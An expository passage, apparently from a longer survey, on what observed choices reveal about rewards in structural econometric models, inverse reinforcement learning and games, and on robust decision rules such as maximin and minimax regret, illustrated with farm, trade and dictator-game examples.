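A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero has to infer an entry cost of −0.5 to explain why firms enter. Cutting this negative cost by 10 per cent makes entry less attractive, so the predicted effect has the wrong sign. If the researcher instead sets the fixed cost to zero, the inferred entry cost is 113.5, and a 10 per cent cut amounts to a large subsidy of 11.35.

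Data may limit the possible behaviour in a new setting without determining it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) shows that the possible predictions form a connected set whose dimension is the rank of a matrix the observer can compute. If the rank is zero, all the candidate rewards give the same prediction. The dimension stays low when the change affects few rewards or the reward formula has few parameters. Inequalities such as α ≥ β can make the set smaller but do not lower its dimension.

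They used this method to re-examine a comparison of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout, who had found that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising entry costs gave the worst. The ranking held under weaker assumptions, but only if scrap values were the same in every state. Without that assumption, entry subsidies could rank higher.

### A farm model with one safe prediction

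Most applied work assumes a more specific form for the reward, which makes more predictions safe. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' version, the reward has a measured part, such as a financial return multiplied by an unknown weight, and an unmeasured part that depends on the action and on states the person can influence. If returns vary enough, choices reveal the weight but not the unmeasured part. Predictions are then safe under changes to the measured part and to how outside conditions evolve, such as how much prices fluctuate.

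They applied this to American farmland, where the owner of a field decides each year whether to plant crops. The measured part of the reward is the return on the land, and the unmeasured part includes costs that depend on how long the field has been out of crops. They fitted one version of the model with the unmeasured costs of not planting set to zero, as an earlier study had done. A second version avoided that assumption by using the resale price of land as a measure of its value to the owner. A statistical test rejected the assumption that those costs are zero.

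In the version with zero costs, planting cost $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year's rest. In the version with resale prices, rest slightly lowered the cost, from $1,229 to $1,119.

Both versions predicted the same response to a lasting 10 per cent rise in crop returns, with a long-run elasticity of 0.57. This prediction is safe because it changes only the measured part. The researchers also simulated a fertiliser tax, which raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of a year's rest. The version with resale prices predicted that cropland would shrink by 16 per cent, and the version with zero costs predicted that it would grow by 32 per cent. The average estimates show why. With zero costs, the benefit of rest was about −$1,862 an acre, so the "tax" became a subsidy of about $186. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, but its results and explanation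 match this reading.)

The resale version assumes that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to its owner, and its 95 per cent interval for the cost of planting after a year's rest is wide, from $284 to $4,020. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the tax prediction depends on the assumptions than that the land prices gave the right answer.

In the investment game of Bellemare and colleagues, expected money is also the measured part, and the social term θ is the unmeasured part. They could estimate the weight on money from the senders' stated beliefs, and so predict how many more people would invest if investing paid a dollar more. The effect of tripling investments instead of doubling them would be harder to predict, because the social term includes any satisfaction at enlarging the total, which would probably grow too.

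### Transfer when the reward depends on the outcome

In the models above, a reward depends on the current state and the action. Skalse and colleagues also let it depend on the next state, which makes transfer to a new setting much harder.

Their theorem concerns two settings with different transition functions. If we assign any number to each state and action, there is always a reward that fits the original data as well as the true reward does, and whose expected value in the new setting equals the assigned number wherever the transitions have changed. The result applies to any data that could in principle be computed from Q-values, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies.

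The proof needs only two linear equations for each state and action. Suppose a selfish proposer offers 2 out of 10 and responders accept three quarters of the time. Let x be the reward if the responder accepts and y the reward if the responder rejects. Even an observer who knows the Q-values learns only the average:

0.75x + 0.25y = 6

In the new setting, responders accept half the time. To make the expected reward of offering 2 equal to some number L, we need

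0.5x + 0.5y = L

The solution is x = 12 − L and y = 3L − 12. The true value is L = 4, which gives rewards of 8 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. But L = 10 fits equally well and gives rewards of 2 for acceptance and 18 for rejection, so a machine using that reward would make low offers to get responders to refuse them. The same method works for any number of possible next states, because two different probability distributions are always linearly independent.

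The theorem applies however small the change is, but a small change requires extreme rewards. If the acceptance rate falls only from 75 to 74 per cent, making L equal to 10 takes a reward of −94 for acceptance and 306 for rejection. If an observer can assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 10, they know that the expected reward of this offer has changed by at most 0.1. So a limit on the size of rewards gives some protection when the new setting is close to the old one.

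Skalse and colleagues point out that requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action eliminates this ambiguity, though some potential shaping usually remains. But even if the reward is then unique, it can be wrong. For example, for the selfish proposer in the earlier comparison with the dictator game, a reward averaged over the responder's answers is valid only at the acceptance rate that produced it.

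A formula for the outcomes' rewards is a better remedy if it describes the proposer's real motives. Fehr-Schmidt utility sets the reward for rejection to zero and the reward for acceptance to 8 − 6β, which leaves one unknown instead of two. An observer who knows the average can work out β and predict the value of the offer at any acceptance rate. If the observer sees only the choices of an exact maximiser, they get a range for β, and in some new settings the best choice will still depend on where β lies in that range. The formula does not fit a proposer who feels humiliated by a rejection.

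Noisy comparisons of fragments avoid the problem in another way, because they reveal the rewards for acceptance and rejection separately.

### When other people respond

In a game, a change that is safe for one person can become unsafe when the other players react to it. Each player treats the others' behaviour as part of the transition function. If a new rule changes how the others behave, every player faces new transitions, even if the rule only adds a fixed amount to someone's reward.

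*On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) gives an example with two firms that decide in each period whether to be active in a market. Two different sets of rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. In one, a firm earns 1.2 when it is alone and loses 1.2 when both are active, with a small entry cost and scrap value. In the other, every reward is zero except when both firms are active. Under both sets, each firm enters with a probability of 57.6 per cent when neither was active in the previous period.

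*Partially Identified Fairness Rewards and Robust Decisions* then adds a fixed 0.25 to the entry cost. The table shows the new probability of entering an empty market.

| Rewards | Before the change | Rival's behaviour held fixed | After both firms adjust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profitable when alone | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% |
| Zero unless both are active | 57.6% | 52.7% | 51.6% |

With the rival's behaviour held fixed, the two sets of rewards predict the same effect of higher entry costs, as the theorem for a single person requires. Once both firms adjust, they predict effects in opposite directions. Higher entry costs keep rivals out, which makes an empty market more attractive if being alone there is profitable, but not if being alone pays nothing.

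Multiple equilibria are not the cause, since the new equilibrium under one set of rewards is not an equilibrium under the other. The paper conjectures that all practically relevant counterfactuals in dynamic games have this problem, but does not prove it.

The same thing can happen in the ultimatum game. Suppose a proposer offers 5 when responders accept an offer of 2 three quarters of the time. This implies that β is above 2/9. The experimenter then introduces a fee for rejecting, and the acceptance rate for an offer of 2 rises to 90 per cent. The proposer's reward hasn't changed, but offering 2 is now worth 7.2 − 5.4β, which is more than 5 if β is below 0.41, so the candidate rewards no longer all favour the same offer.

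Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study what an observer must see to avoid this. A player's choices reveal only an average over what the other players might do, like the average of 6 in the proposer's case. Watching the player face opponents who behave differently adds another equation. Changing how actions affect later states provides different information, and Liu and Lin prove that neither kind of variation can replace the other. With two states, two actions for the opponent and no restrictions on the rewards, an observer needs at least three opponent policies and two transition functions.

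Meeting this minimum may not help much in practice. Three opponents who enter a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 are technically enough, but such small differences magnify errors. If an observer compared proposers at acceptance rates of 75 and 74 per cent, for example, an error of 0.1 in one of the two averages would shift the estimated difference between the rewards for acceptance and rejection by 10 units. Liu and Lin found a similar problem in data on American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of 2,204 route-quarters, so American's response to its absence was hard to measure. The interval for the best-measured contrast that depended on the rival was 52.7 log-odds units wide, although observed behaviour spanned only 8.9.

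A machine that only has to respond to known opponents has an easier task than a researcher who has to predict how everyone will behave. An observer who knows the reward up to a constant can work out the best response to any specified behaviour, though not the person's absolute welfare. The researcher also needs to know which equilibrium the players will reach, since there may be more than one, as in Hashidate's prisoner's dilemma. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, therefore derive a set of predicted outcomes from each candidate reward and then collect these predictions across the whole identified set.

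## How to choose when the candidate rewards disagree

A person who keeps all 10 units in the standard dictator game has a β between 0 and 1/2. That range does not show whether a machine acting for them at m = 3 should give 2.5 units (best if β is above 1/4) or keep everything (best if β is below 1/4).

The machine can still discard some options. Giving more than 2.5 units costs the person money and leaves them with less than the recipient, so it is worse than giving 2.5 whatever β is. Decision theorists call such an option dominated, and Manski reports a consensus that nobody should choose one. None of the gifts from 0 to 2.5 is dominated, because smaller gifts are better if β = 0 and larger gifts are better if β = 1/2. Manski considers choosing among undominated options the hard part of decision making under uncertainty, and argues that people can defend such a choice as reasonable but not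 as optimal.

### Three rules

For gifts g from 0 to 2.5, the person's utility at m = 3 is

u(g, β) = 10(1 − β) + g(4β − 1)

The examples below apply three standard rules to this formula. They are simple calculations, not published findings. They include β = 1/2 for convenience. They measure utility in the giver's money, as the original Fehr-Schmidt formula does, so an equal split of x units each is worth x to everyone.

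Maximin utility selects the option with the best worst case:

max over g of [min over β of u(g, β)]

For any gift below 2.5 the giver is ahead, so a higher β lowers utility. The worst case is therefore β = 1/2, where utility is 5 + g. That utility is highest at g = 2.5, so the machine gives 2.5 and keeps 7.5. The person's utility is then 7.5 for any β.

That guarantee is the main argument for maximin, and the main objection is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose treatment A would save between 50 and 60 per cent of patients and treatment B between 30 and 90 per cent. Maximin selects A because 50 is more than 30, and would still select A if B might save everyone. Maximin can also fail to reject a dominated option. At m = 1, every gift from 0 to 5 has a worst case of 5, so maximin ranks them equally, even though keeping everything is better for every β below 1/2. The machine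 should therefore remove dominated options before applying maximin.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best that the machine could have done if it had known β:

min over g of [max over β of (best utility at β − u(g, β))]

If β is below 1/4, keeping everything is best, and giving g causes a regret of g(1 − 4β). This is largest at β = 0, where it equals g. If β is above 1/4, giving 2.5 is best, and giving g causes a regret of (2.5 − g)(4β − 1). This is largest at β = 1/2, where it equals 2.5 − g. The worst-case regret is the larger of g and 2.5 − g, which is smallest when they are equal, at g = 1.25. The machine therefore keeps 8.75 units, and its regret is at most 1.25. Either keeping everything or giving 2.5 could cause a regret of 2.5.

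With the two treatments, choosing A risks losing 40 percentage points (90 − 50) and choosing B risks losing 30 (60 − 30), so minimax regret favours B. If a planner can divide the patients, Manski's formula assigns 40/70 of them, or 57 per cent, to B. The largest possible loss then falls to about 17 points. Manski argues for diversifying in this way because it limits the damage from either mistake.

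A drawback of minimax regret is that a new option can change the recommendation even when the rule does not select that option. Suppose both players receive an extra 8 units, which adds 8 to every utility, and the giver can now also destroy the recipient's 8 units to gain 2. A selfish giver would like this option best, so at β = 0 the regret from a gift of g rises from g to 2 + g. The machine would now give 0.25 instead of 1.25, and it would not use the new option, which could cause a regret of 5.5. In this example, the new option would not change the recommendation under maximin or averaging.

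Another common complaint is that the worst cases may be implausible. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that proofs about worst-case regret often rely on extreme distributions that are unlikely in practice. In the giver's case, the answer depends only on the two endpoints of the range for β, however unlikely they are.

Averaging requires a prior, π, which is a probability distribution over the candidates. The machine then maximises expected utility:

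max over g of ∫ u(g, β) dπ(β)

If every β from 0 to 1/2 is equally likely, the average β is 1/4 and the average of 4β − 1 is zero. Every gift from 0 to 2.5 then has an expected utility of 7.5, so the rule ranks keeping any amount from 7.5 to 10 equally.

Averaging lets the machine take account of how plausible each candidate is. For example, in the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999, everyone with a β below 1/2 has a β of either 0 or 0.25. A machine that used this distribution as its prior would keep all 10 units. But the distribution was only one of many that fit the ultimatum data, and more choices from the standard dictator game would never correct it. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023) emphasise in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* that data do not update a prior about the part of a parameter they cannot identify, so the decision depends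 on the prior even in very large samples.

Assigning equal probabilities does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which parameter gets them. When the giver is ahead, Fehr-Schmidt utility can be written as

(1 − β)·own + β·other

The weight on the other person's money relative to the giver's own is a = β/(1 − β), which ranges from 0 to 1 as β goes from 0 to 1/2. If all values of a are equally likely, the average β is 0.31 instead of 0.25, and the machine should give 2.5.

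### The effect of normalisation

The positive number that rescales a reward without changing its ranking of policies can be different for each β, since each candidate is a complete reward by itself. Dividing the giver's utility by 1 − β gives

v(g, β) = 10 + g(4β − 1)/(1 − β)

For any given β, u and v rank all gifts the same way and imply the same choices between gambles. A researcher who started from Hashidate's model of the prisoner's dilemma would use v, because v equals the altruism utility in that model, own + a·other.

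The change in v for each unit given is s(β) = (4β − 1)/(1 − β), which rises from −1 at β = 0 to 0 at β = 1/4 and 2 at β = 1/2.

- For maximin, the worst case of any gift is now β = 0, where v = 10 − g. This is highest at g = 0, so the machine keeps all 10 units.
- For minimax regret, the largest regret is g if β is below 1/4 and 2(2.5 − g) if β is above it. These are equal at g = 5/3, so the machine keeps 8.33 units.
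- For averaging, s(β) can be rewritten as 3/(1 − β) − 4. Its average over β from 0 to 1/2 is 6 ln 2 − 4, or about 0.16. Since this is positive, the machine gives 2.5 and keeps 7.5.

Maximin and averaging have therefore moved to opposite ends of the range. For averaging, dividing the utility by 1 − β is equivalent to keeping the original utility and giving more weight to high values of β, which raises the average β from 0.25 to 0.28.

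The choice of zero point can also affect the decision. Subtracting 10(1 − β) from the original utility makes keeping everything worth zero for every β. This doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret or averaging, because at each β it changes the utility of every gift by the same amount. But the worst-case utility of giving g is now −g, at β = 0, so maximin switches from keeping 7.5 to keeping 10.

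The table shows how much the machine keeps under each normalisation. The last row sets the better of keeping 10 and keeping 7.5 to one and the worse to zero, separately for each β. (At β = 1/4 the two are equally good, so this scale is undefined there.)

| Normalisation | Maximin | Minimax regret | Uniform average over β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original utility | 7.5 | 8.75 | Indifferent from 7.5 to 10 |
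| Keeping everything is worth zero | 10 | 8.75 | Indifferent from 7.5 to 10 |
| Divided by 1 − β | 10 | 8.33 | 7.5 |
| Best option is one, worst is zero | 8.75 | 8.75 | Indifferent from 7.5 to 10 |

In the first three rows, maximin favours the action that looks safe. In the original utility, an equal split is worth 7.5 under every candidate, so giving 2.5 looks safe and keeping everything looks like a gamble. In the next two rows, keeping everything has the same value under every candidate, so it looks safe instead. The person's choices in the standard game are consistent with both descriptions.

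Minimax regret varies less in the table, but a different scale could produce any gift between 0 and 2.5. Suppose we multiply the original utility by c for every β above 1/4 and leave the other candidates alone. The two largest regrets are then g and c(2.5 − g), and minimax regret gives

g = 2.5c/(1 + c)

A very small c leads to almost no giving and a very large c to a gift of almost 2.5.

Some researchers deliberately weight one kind of mistake more heavily, which has a similar effect. According to Opocher, Tetenov (2012) multiplied the regret from wrongly adopting a new policy by a factor K. In a model with normally distributed estimates, requiring significance at the 5 per cent level is equivalent to setting K to about 102. If wrongly giving money away counted 102 times as much as wrongly keeping it, the machine in the example would give only 0.02 units.

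All three rules require a choice of normalisation when the candidates disagree, but not when they agree. For example, at any m up to 1, keeping everything is the best policy for this person under every candidate, and it stays the best however we shift or rescale each candidate's utility.

### Justifying a normalisation

Most econometric work on these rules concerns uncertainty about facts, where a common scale is often available. For example, in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study whether Colombia should have raised the test score that students needed for a college subsidy. Each subsidy cost $12,234, and the benefit of one more student attending college was valued at $59,744. The subsidy's effect on attendance among the students who would lose it was unknown, but a dollar had the same value whatever that effect was.

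Manski proposes that society should specify the welfare function and researchers should list the possible facts. But with fairness rewards, the uncertainty is about values. His proposal does not settle how to compare a loss to a selfish person with a loss to a fair-minded one when the machine does not know which of them it is acting for.

Money is the obvious common unit, and Opocher suggests interpreting regret as compensation, so that the worst-case regret is the most a policymaker might have to pay to make up for mistakes. Opocher adds that this may not be a real quantity, because the mistakes may be impossible to identify. In a fairness problem, the amount also depends on who is paid. Suppose the machine keeps everything and β turns out to be 1/2, so the giver has lost 2.5 units of the original utility. Paying each player 2.5 units would make up for this, because the gap between them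 stays the same. If only the giver is paid, the payment must be 5 units, because the wider gap cancels half the benefit of each unit.

The original utility thus measures regret by a payment to each player, while v measures it by a payment to the giver alone. Although both measure regret in money, the minimax-regret choice is to keep 8.75 under the original utility and 8.33 under v. If the machine's operator would owe damages only to the person it acts for, v is the more natural choice.

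Another approach is to fix the values of two outcomes. The original utility is 0 when both players have nothing and 10 when both have 10, which assumes that the move from the first outcome to the second is worth the same to everyone, whatever their β. By contrast, v assigns 10 when the giver has 10 and the other person has nothing. This assumes that a fair-minded person enjoys having all the money as much as a selfish person does.

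These assumptions imply different accounts of how caring about fairness affects a person. In the original utility, it is a burden, since it lowers the utility of a person who is ahead and never raises it. In v, it is a source of pleasure, so a split of 7.5 each is worth 7.5 to a selfish person and 15 to a person with β = 1/2. Observing more choices cannot show which account is right. Asking people how satisfied they are might help, but we would have to assume they use the answer scale in the same way.

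Setting the best available option to one and the worst to zero avoids using money or a fixed pair of outcomes to define the scale, but it treats every disagreement as equally important. A person with β = 0.24 would lose only 0.1 units of the original utility from giving 2.5, yet this scale treats that loss as no smaller than a selfish person's loss of 2.5. The scale also depends on which options are available. If we included giving away all 10 units, the worst outcome could leave the giver with nothing and the recipient with 30. Its utility is −30α, and a dictator's choices to keep everything give no information about α.

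If no normalisation is clearly right, the designer can at least check several. Across those in the table, the minimax regret choice keeps between 8.33 and 8.75 units, while the maximin choice keeps between 7.5 and 10. The designer should be less willing to rely on maximin here, unless they have a good reason to prefer one normalisation.

### When the limits on β are estimates

Finite data add another kind of uncertainty, because the limits of the identified set may be estimates. Suppose the same person also offered 5 in an ultimatum game where the only alternatives were 0 and 2. If the person knew the acceptance rate p for an offer of 2, their choice implies that β is at least (8 − 5/p)/6. With p = 0.75, β is between 2/9 and 1/2, and on the original scale minimax regret gives 2.25 units at m = 3. An observer who has seen only a few responders has to estimate p, so the lower limit on β is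 also an estimate.

More data on responders would determine p but would not show where β lies between its limits. Christensen and colleagues treat these two kinds of uncertainty differently. They take the worst case over what the data cannot settle and average over what the data can. In this example, the method has two steps:

1. For each possible p, find the largest regret that a gift could cause over all values of β between the limits. Call it R(g, p).
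2. Average R(g, p) over the values of p that are plausible given the data, and choose the gift with the lowest average.

For the averaging step, Christensen and colleagues use either a Bayesian posterior for p or a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the estimate varies. The choice of prior for p matters less as data accumulate, unlike the choice of prior for β within its limits. One could in principle take the worst case over p as well, but they point out that the resulting problem is often too hard to solve.

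Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.65 or 0.85, and gifts come in steps of 0.25. If p is 0.65, β could be as low as 0.05, and a gift of 2.5 could cause a regret of 1.99. If p is 0.85, β is at least 0.35, so giving 2.5 is best under every candidate. The average worst-case regret is 0.99 for a gift of 2.5 and 1.02 for a gift of 2.25, so the machine should give 2.5.

An observer who treated the estimate of 0.75 as the truth would have chosen 2.25. Econometricians call this a plug-in rule. Christensen and colleagues prove that plug-in rules can be worse than their method, even in large samples, when the worst-case regret has kinks. The example has a kink at the value of p where all the candidates begin to agree.

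They show the difference with the decision whether to offer job training to young men in Germany in 2010, based on 14 randomised trials of other programmes. They assumed that the effects of training in two populations could differ by at most an amount that depended on how different the populations were. Each trial then implied a lower and an upper limit for the effect in Germany, and they used the tightest limits. The two highest lower limits were −0.319, from an American trial, and −0.330, from a Brazilian one. The trials' standard errors averaged 0.034, so either limit could really be the higher one.

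The larger of two uncertain numbers is on average higher than the larger of their two estimates, and averaging takes this into account. As a result, the averaging method recommended training the young men, while the plug-in rule recommended against it. Both recommended training the young women. The example depends heavily on the assumed limit on differences between populations. Christensen and colleagues had to make this limit ten times looser than in an earlier study of the same trials, because otherwise no effect was consistent with all the trials.

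Opocher describes a different method for estimated sets, by Andrews and Chen (2025). It starts from a confidence set, chooses the policy with the best worst case in that set, and reports the largest regret the policy could cause there. If a 95 per cent confidence interval for p ran from 0.65 to 0.85, the machine would give 2.5 and its designer could state with 95 per cent confidence that the regret was at most 1.99. However, the method selects the policy by maximin, so the normalisation matters again. With v, the machine would keep everything, and the reported regret would be 5.

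### When a mixture of policies is better

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye's work on choosing between a new policy and the status quo gives more general results. In the simplest version, which Qiu and Stoye set out, a policymaker has one estimate of the new policy's effect, normally distributed around μ with standard error σ. The true effect could differ from μ by up to k, for instance because the estimate comes from another population. A larger sample would reduce σ but not k.

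Montiel Olea and colleagues (2025) prove that no decision rule in this kind of problem is dominated, even one that adopts the policy only when the estimate is negative. When μ is close to zero, the true effect could be positive or negative. A rule that adopts the policy more often than another does better if the effect is positive and worse if it is negative, so neither rule dominates the other. Without this ambiguity, only rules that adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds some threshold would be undominated.

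They also prove that under maximin the policymaker should keep the status quo regardless of the data. This result assumes that the welfare from the status quo is known. If it is unknown and both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically satisfies maximin.

Under minimax regret, the answer depends on the size of k compared with σ. Consider the simple rule of adopting the policy if the estimate is positive. Suppose μ is slightly negative, at −t, but the true effect is as high as it can be, at k − t. The policymaker will wrongly reject the policy with probability Φ(t/σ), so the expected regret is

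(k − t)Φ(t/σ)

At t = 0 this is k/2. As t increases, each mistake does less harm but mistakes become more frequent. The increase in frequency matters more at first if k is greater than σ√(π/2), or about 1.25σ.

If k is below that threshold, the simple rule is the only optimal one, so the policymaker should act as if there were no ambiguity. For example, with σ = 1 and k = 1, an estimate of 0.1 is enough to adopt the policy for everyone, even though the estimated range for the true effect runs from −0.9 to 1.1.

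If k is above the threshold, the policymaker can do better than the simple rule by adopting the policy for only part of the population, or with a probability below one, when the estimate is close to zero. This makes the decision less sensitive to small changes in the estimate. The lowest possible worst-case regret is then k/2. With σ = 1, doing so reduces worst-case regret only from 1.05 to 1 when k = 2, but from 7.9 to 5 when k = 10.

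Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many optimal rules in this case. Two of them are:

- a linear rule, in which the share receiving the policy rises in a straight line from zero to 100 per cent as the estimate goes from −k* to k*, where k* is a positive number below k that shrinks towards zero as k falls towards the threshold;
- a smooth rule, in which the share is Φ(estimate/√(2k²/π − σ²)).

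Any weighted average of the two is also optimal. The table shows the share of people who would receive the policy if σ = 1 and k = 2, in which case k* is about 1.88.

| Estimate | Linear rule | Smooth rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 77% | 79% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% |

The two rules have the same worst-case regret, so minimax regret gives no reason to prefer either. Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest choosing the one that randomizes over the smallest range of estimates, because policymakers may be reluctant to treat similar people differently. Among rules that respond to the estimate in a regular way, this is the linear rule. Both rules reach their maximum regret when μ is zero, but the linear rule has lower worst-case regret than the smooth rule at many other values of μ.

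In the Colombian example, the estimated loss from raising the required score was about $6,300 for each student who would lose the subsidy. Qiu and Stoye tried three possible increases, each with three assumptions about how quickly the subsidy's effect could change with the score. The linear rule rejected an increase outright in five of the nine cases. In the other four, where the ambiguity was greatest, it recommended raising the score with a probability between 6 and 24 per cent.

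Opocher doubts that such recommendations are practical, since it is hard to imagine a policymaker assigning a policy to a whole population at random. This is less of a problem for the machine in the dictator game, which can divide the money. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, giving 1.25 has the same expected utility as tossing a coin between giving nothing and giving 2.5. The sure gift would be better if the dislike of being ahead grew more than proportionally with the gap, as Stanley and colleagues found it does. A coin toss between equally deserving recipients also creates the kind of inequality that a fairness reward is supposed to penalise. The standard models leave out this inequality by assuming that welfare is an average over people.

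These results assume that estimates are exactly normal, which is rarely true. Researchers usually justify this assumption by letting the sample grow, but here sampling error would then disappear while the ambiguity stayed the same. The trade-off between them would vanish, and too many rules would look equally good. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, solve this by letting k shrink at the same rate as σ. The threshold of 1.25σ then holds approximately for large samples of data that are not normal. For datasets so large that ambiguity is the only real concern, they recommend the plug-in rule.

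They keep the original regret for each possible effect, whereas Christensen and colleagues first replace it with the worst case over the identified set. Xu (2026) extends Christensen and colleagues' approach to minimax decisions and randomised rules. Qiu and Stoye describe this literature as still in flux, because different ways of taking the limit lead to different optimal rules.

For the giver at m = 3, the gain from giving 2.5 instead of nothing is between −2.5 and 2.5 in the original utility. With no sampling error, this means μ = 0 and k = 2.5, and the optimal mixture puts half the weight on each policy, which is a gift of 1.25. With v, the gain is between −2.5 and 5, so μ = 1.25 and k = 3.75, and the optimal mixture puts two thirds of the weight on giving, which is a gift of 1.67. The results of the statistical methods therefore also depend on the normalisation, and a larger sample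 would not change that.

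## Computing a robust policy when decisions follow one another

In a single dictator game, a machine can apply maximin, minimax regret or averaging by comparing a few gifts. Over many rounds, each gift can change the situation the machine faces later, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Planning methods avoid listing the policies by working with how often a policy takes each action.

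### Counting visits

Suppose a machine plays repeated dictator games for the person who kept all 10 units at m = 1, and whose β is therefore between 0 and 1/2. In every round the machine gets 10 new units and either keeps them all or gives enough to leave both players with the same amount. A sponsor triples the gifts of anyone who shared in the previous round. The first round has m = 1, so the machine must share once without the tripling before it can share at m = 3. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

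An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later visits:

f(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(state s and action a at step t)]

where the indicator 1(...) equals one if the event happens and zero otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of rounds is 10. A policy of always keeping spends all 10 on keeping at m = 1. A policy of always splitting spends 1 on splitting at m = 1 and 9 on splitting at m = 3.

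The value of a policy is the sum of f(s, a)·r(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the reward for any fixed policy. Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, keeping is worth 10(1 − β) in either state, and splitting is worth 5 at m = 1 and 7.5 at m = 3. Always keeping is therefore worth 100(1 − β), and always splitting is worth 5 + 9 × 7.5 = 72.5. The best policy is to keep if β is below 0.275 and to split if it is above.

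The visits must also be consistent with each other. For every state,

visits = starts + γ × arrivals from the previous round

Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the total visits to s. So if the reward is known, finding the best policy is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Computers can solve very large linear programs quickly.

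### The rewards that fit a demonstration

The set of rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator also has a linear description. If f_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a reward r fits when r·f_E is at least r·f for every other policy's f, and each of these conditions is linear in r. There is one condition per policy, which is too many to write down. If the demonstrator visits every state, the earlier condition for optimality-preserving changes, with ties allowed, gives a shorter description:

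r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

Here the state value V(s) can be any number. The advantage A(s, a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and zero or negative for all others.

If a reward fits, so does every positive multiple of it, so the set is unbounded. The designer must limit the set, because otherwise the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy. In the sponsor's game, the Fehr-Schmidt formula limits it to a line segment, with one reward for each β from 0 to 1/2. In general, a bounded set defined by linear constraints Cr ≤ d is a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides and corners.

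### Maximin is a linear program

With occupancy measures, the maximin problem is

max over f of [min over r of r·f], with Cr ≤ d

For a fixed policy, the inner problem is a linear program. By linear programming duality, its minimum equals the maximum of −d·y over all y ≥ 0 with Cᵀy = −f, where y has one entry for each constraint on the reward. Both steps are now maximisations, so the machine can choose f and y together in one linear program.

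The worst case in the sponsor's game is β = 1/2, as in the single game, and keeping is then worth 5. The machine always splits, which guarantees 72.5.

### Why minimax regret is harder

Planning under reward uncertainty predates its use in IRL. Most early work on imprecise decision processes used maximin, and its algorithms mainly dealt with unknown transitions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered unknown rewards and argued for minimax regret because maximin leads to overly cautious policies. The limits on rewards could come from experts, answers to questions or observed behaviour.

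For a policy f, the largest regret is

max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)

where g is the occupancy measure of a rival policy. The term r·g multiplies two unknowns, so this is not a linear program. The largest regret always occurs at a corner of the polytope, but there can be too many corners to check. With separate upper and lower limits on 50 rewards, there are 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Solving the problem one round at a time doesn't work either, because the worst-case reward could then change between rounds. The machine would be guarding against a person whose β is 0 in one round and 1/2 in the next.

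Regan and Boutilier build up a list of troublesome rewards instead:

1. Find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret against the rewards on the list. This is a linear program.
2. Search the whole polytope for the reward that gives this policy its largest regret.
3. If that regret is larger than the one in step 1, add the reward to the list and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 takes the most computation. It requires solving a mixed-integer program with a variable for each state and action, which equals 1 if the rival policy takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise.

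Suppose the list for the sponsor's game starts with β = 0. Always keeping has no regret there, but step 2 finds a regret of 22.5 at β = 1/2. With both values on the list, the best occupancy measure puts 55 per cent of the weight on always keeping and 45 per cent on always splitting. Its regret is 12.4 at both ends and lower in between, so the search stops. The corresponding policy splits with a probability of about 7.6 per cent in each round at m = 1, and always splits after the first split.

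On random problems, the time for an exact solution grew quickly with the number of states. Allowing fractions in step 2 was much faster, and the resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10 per cent.

Regan and Boutilier also used the solution to decide what to ask the user. Each question is whether a particular reward is above some number, and the method favours rewards for actions that the robust policy or its worst-case rival takes often. In problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no answers on average. The ranges for the rewards still had 68 per cent of their original total length, so most of the uncertainty about the reward did not affect the choice of policy.

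### Worst-case methods in IRL

In their paper on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli turned the worst-case idea into a general method for reward learning. Their later work cites this paper under a different title, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The designer specifies the loss from each possible output under each reward, and the method chooses the output whose largest loss is smallest. If the output is a policy for a new setting, the loss is regret and the computation is as hard as before. They call the worst-case loss that remains the "uninformativeness" of the data, which is 12.4 units in the sponsor's game.

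The measure can show that a disagreement hardly matters. In one of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, action 1 is worth 1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, while action 2 is worth 0 and 1 respectively. Action 1 is best under the first reward and action 2 under the second, but always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1. The paper wrongly says that mixing the actions equally would be better, when an equal mixture loses 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes action 2 about 9 per cent of the time, which reduces the largest loss only to 0.09.

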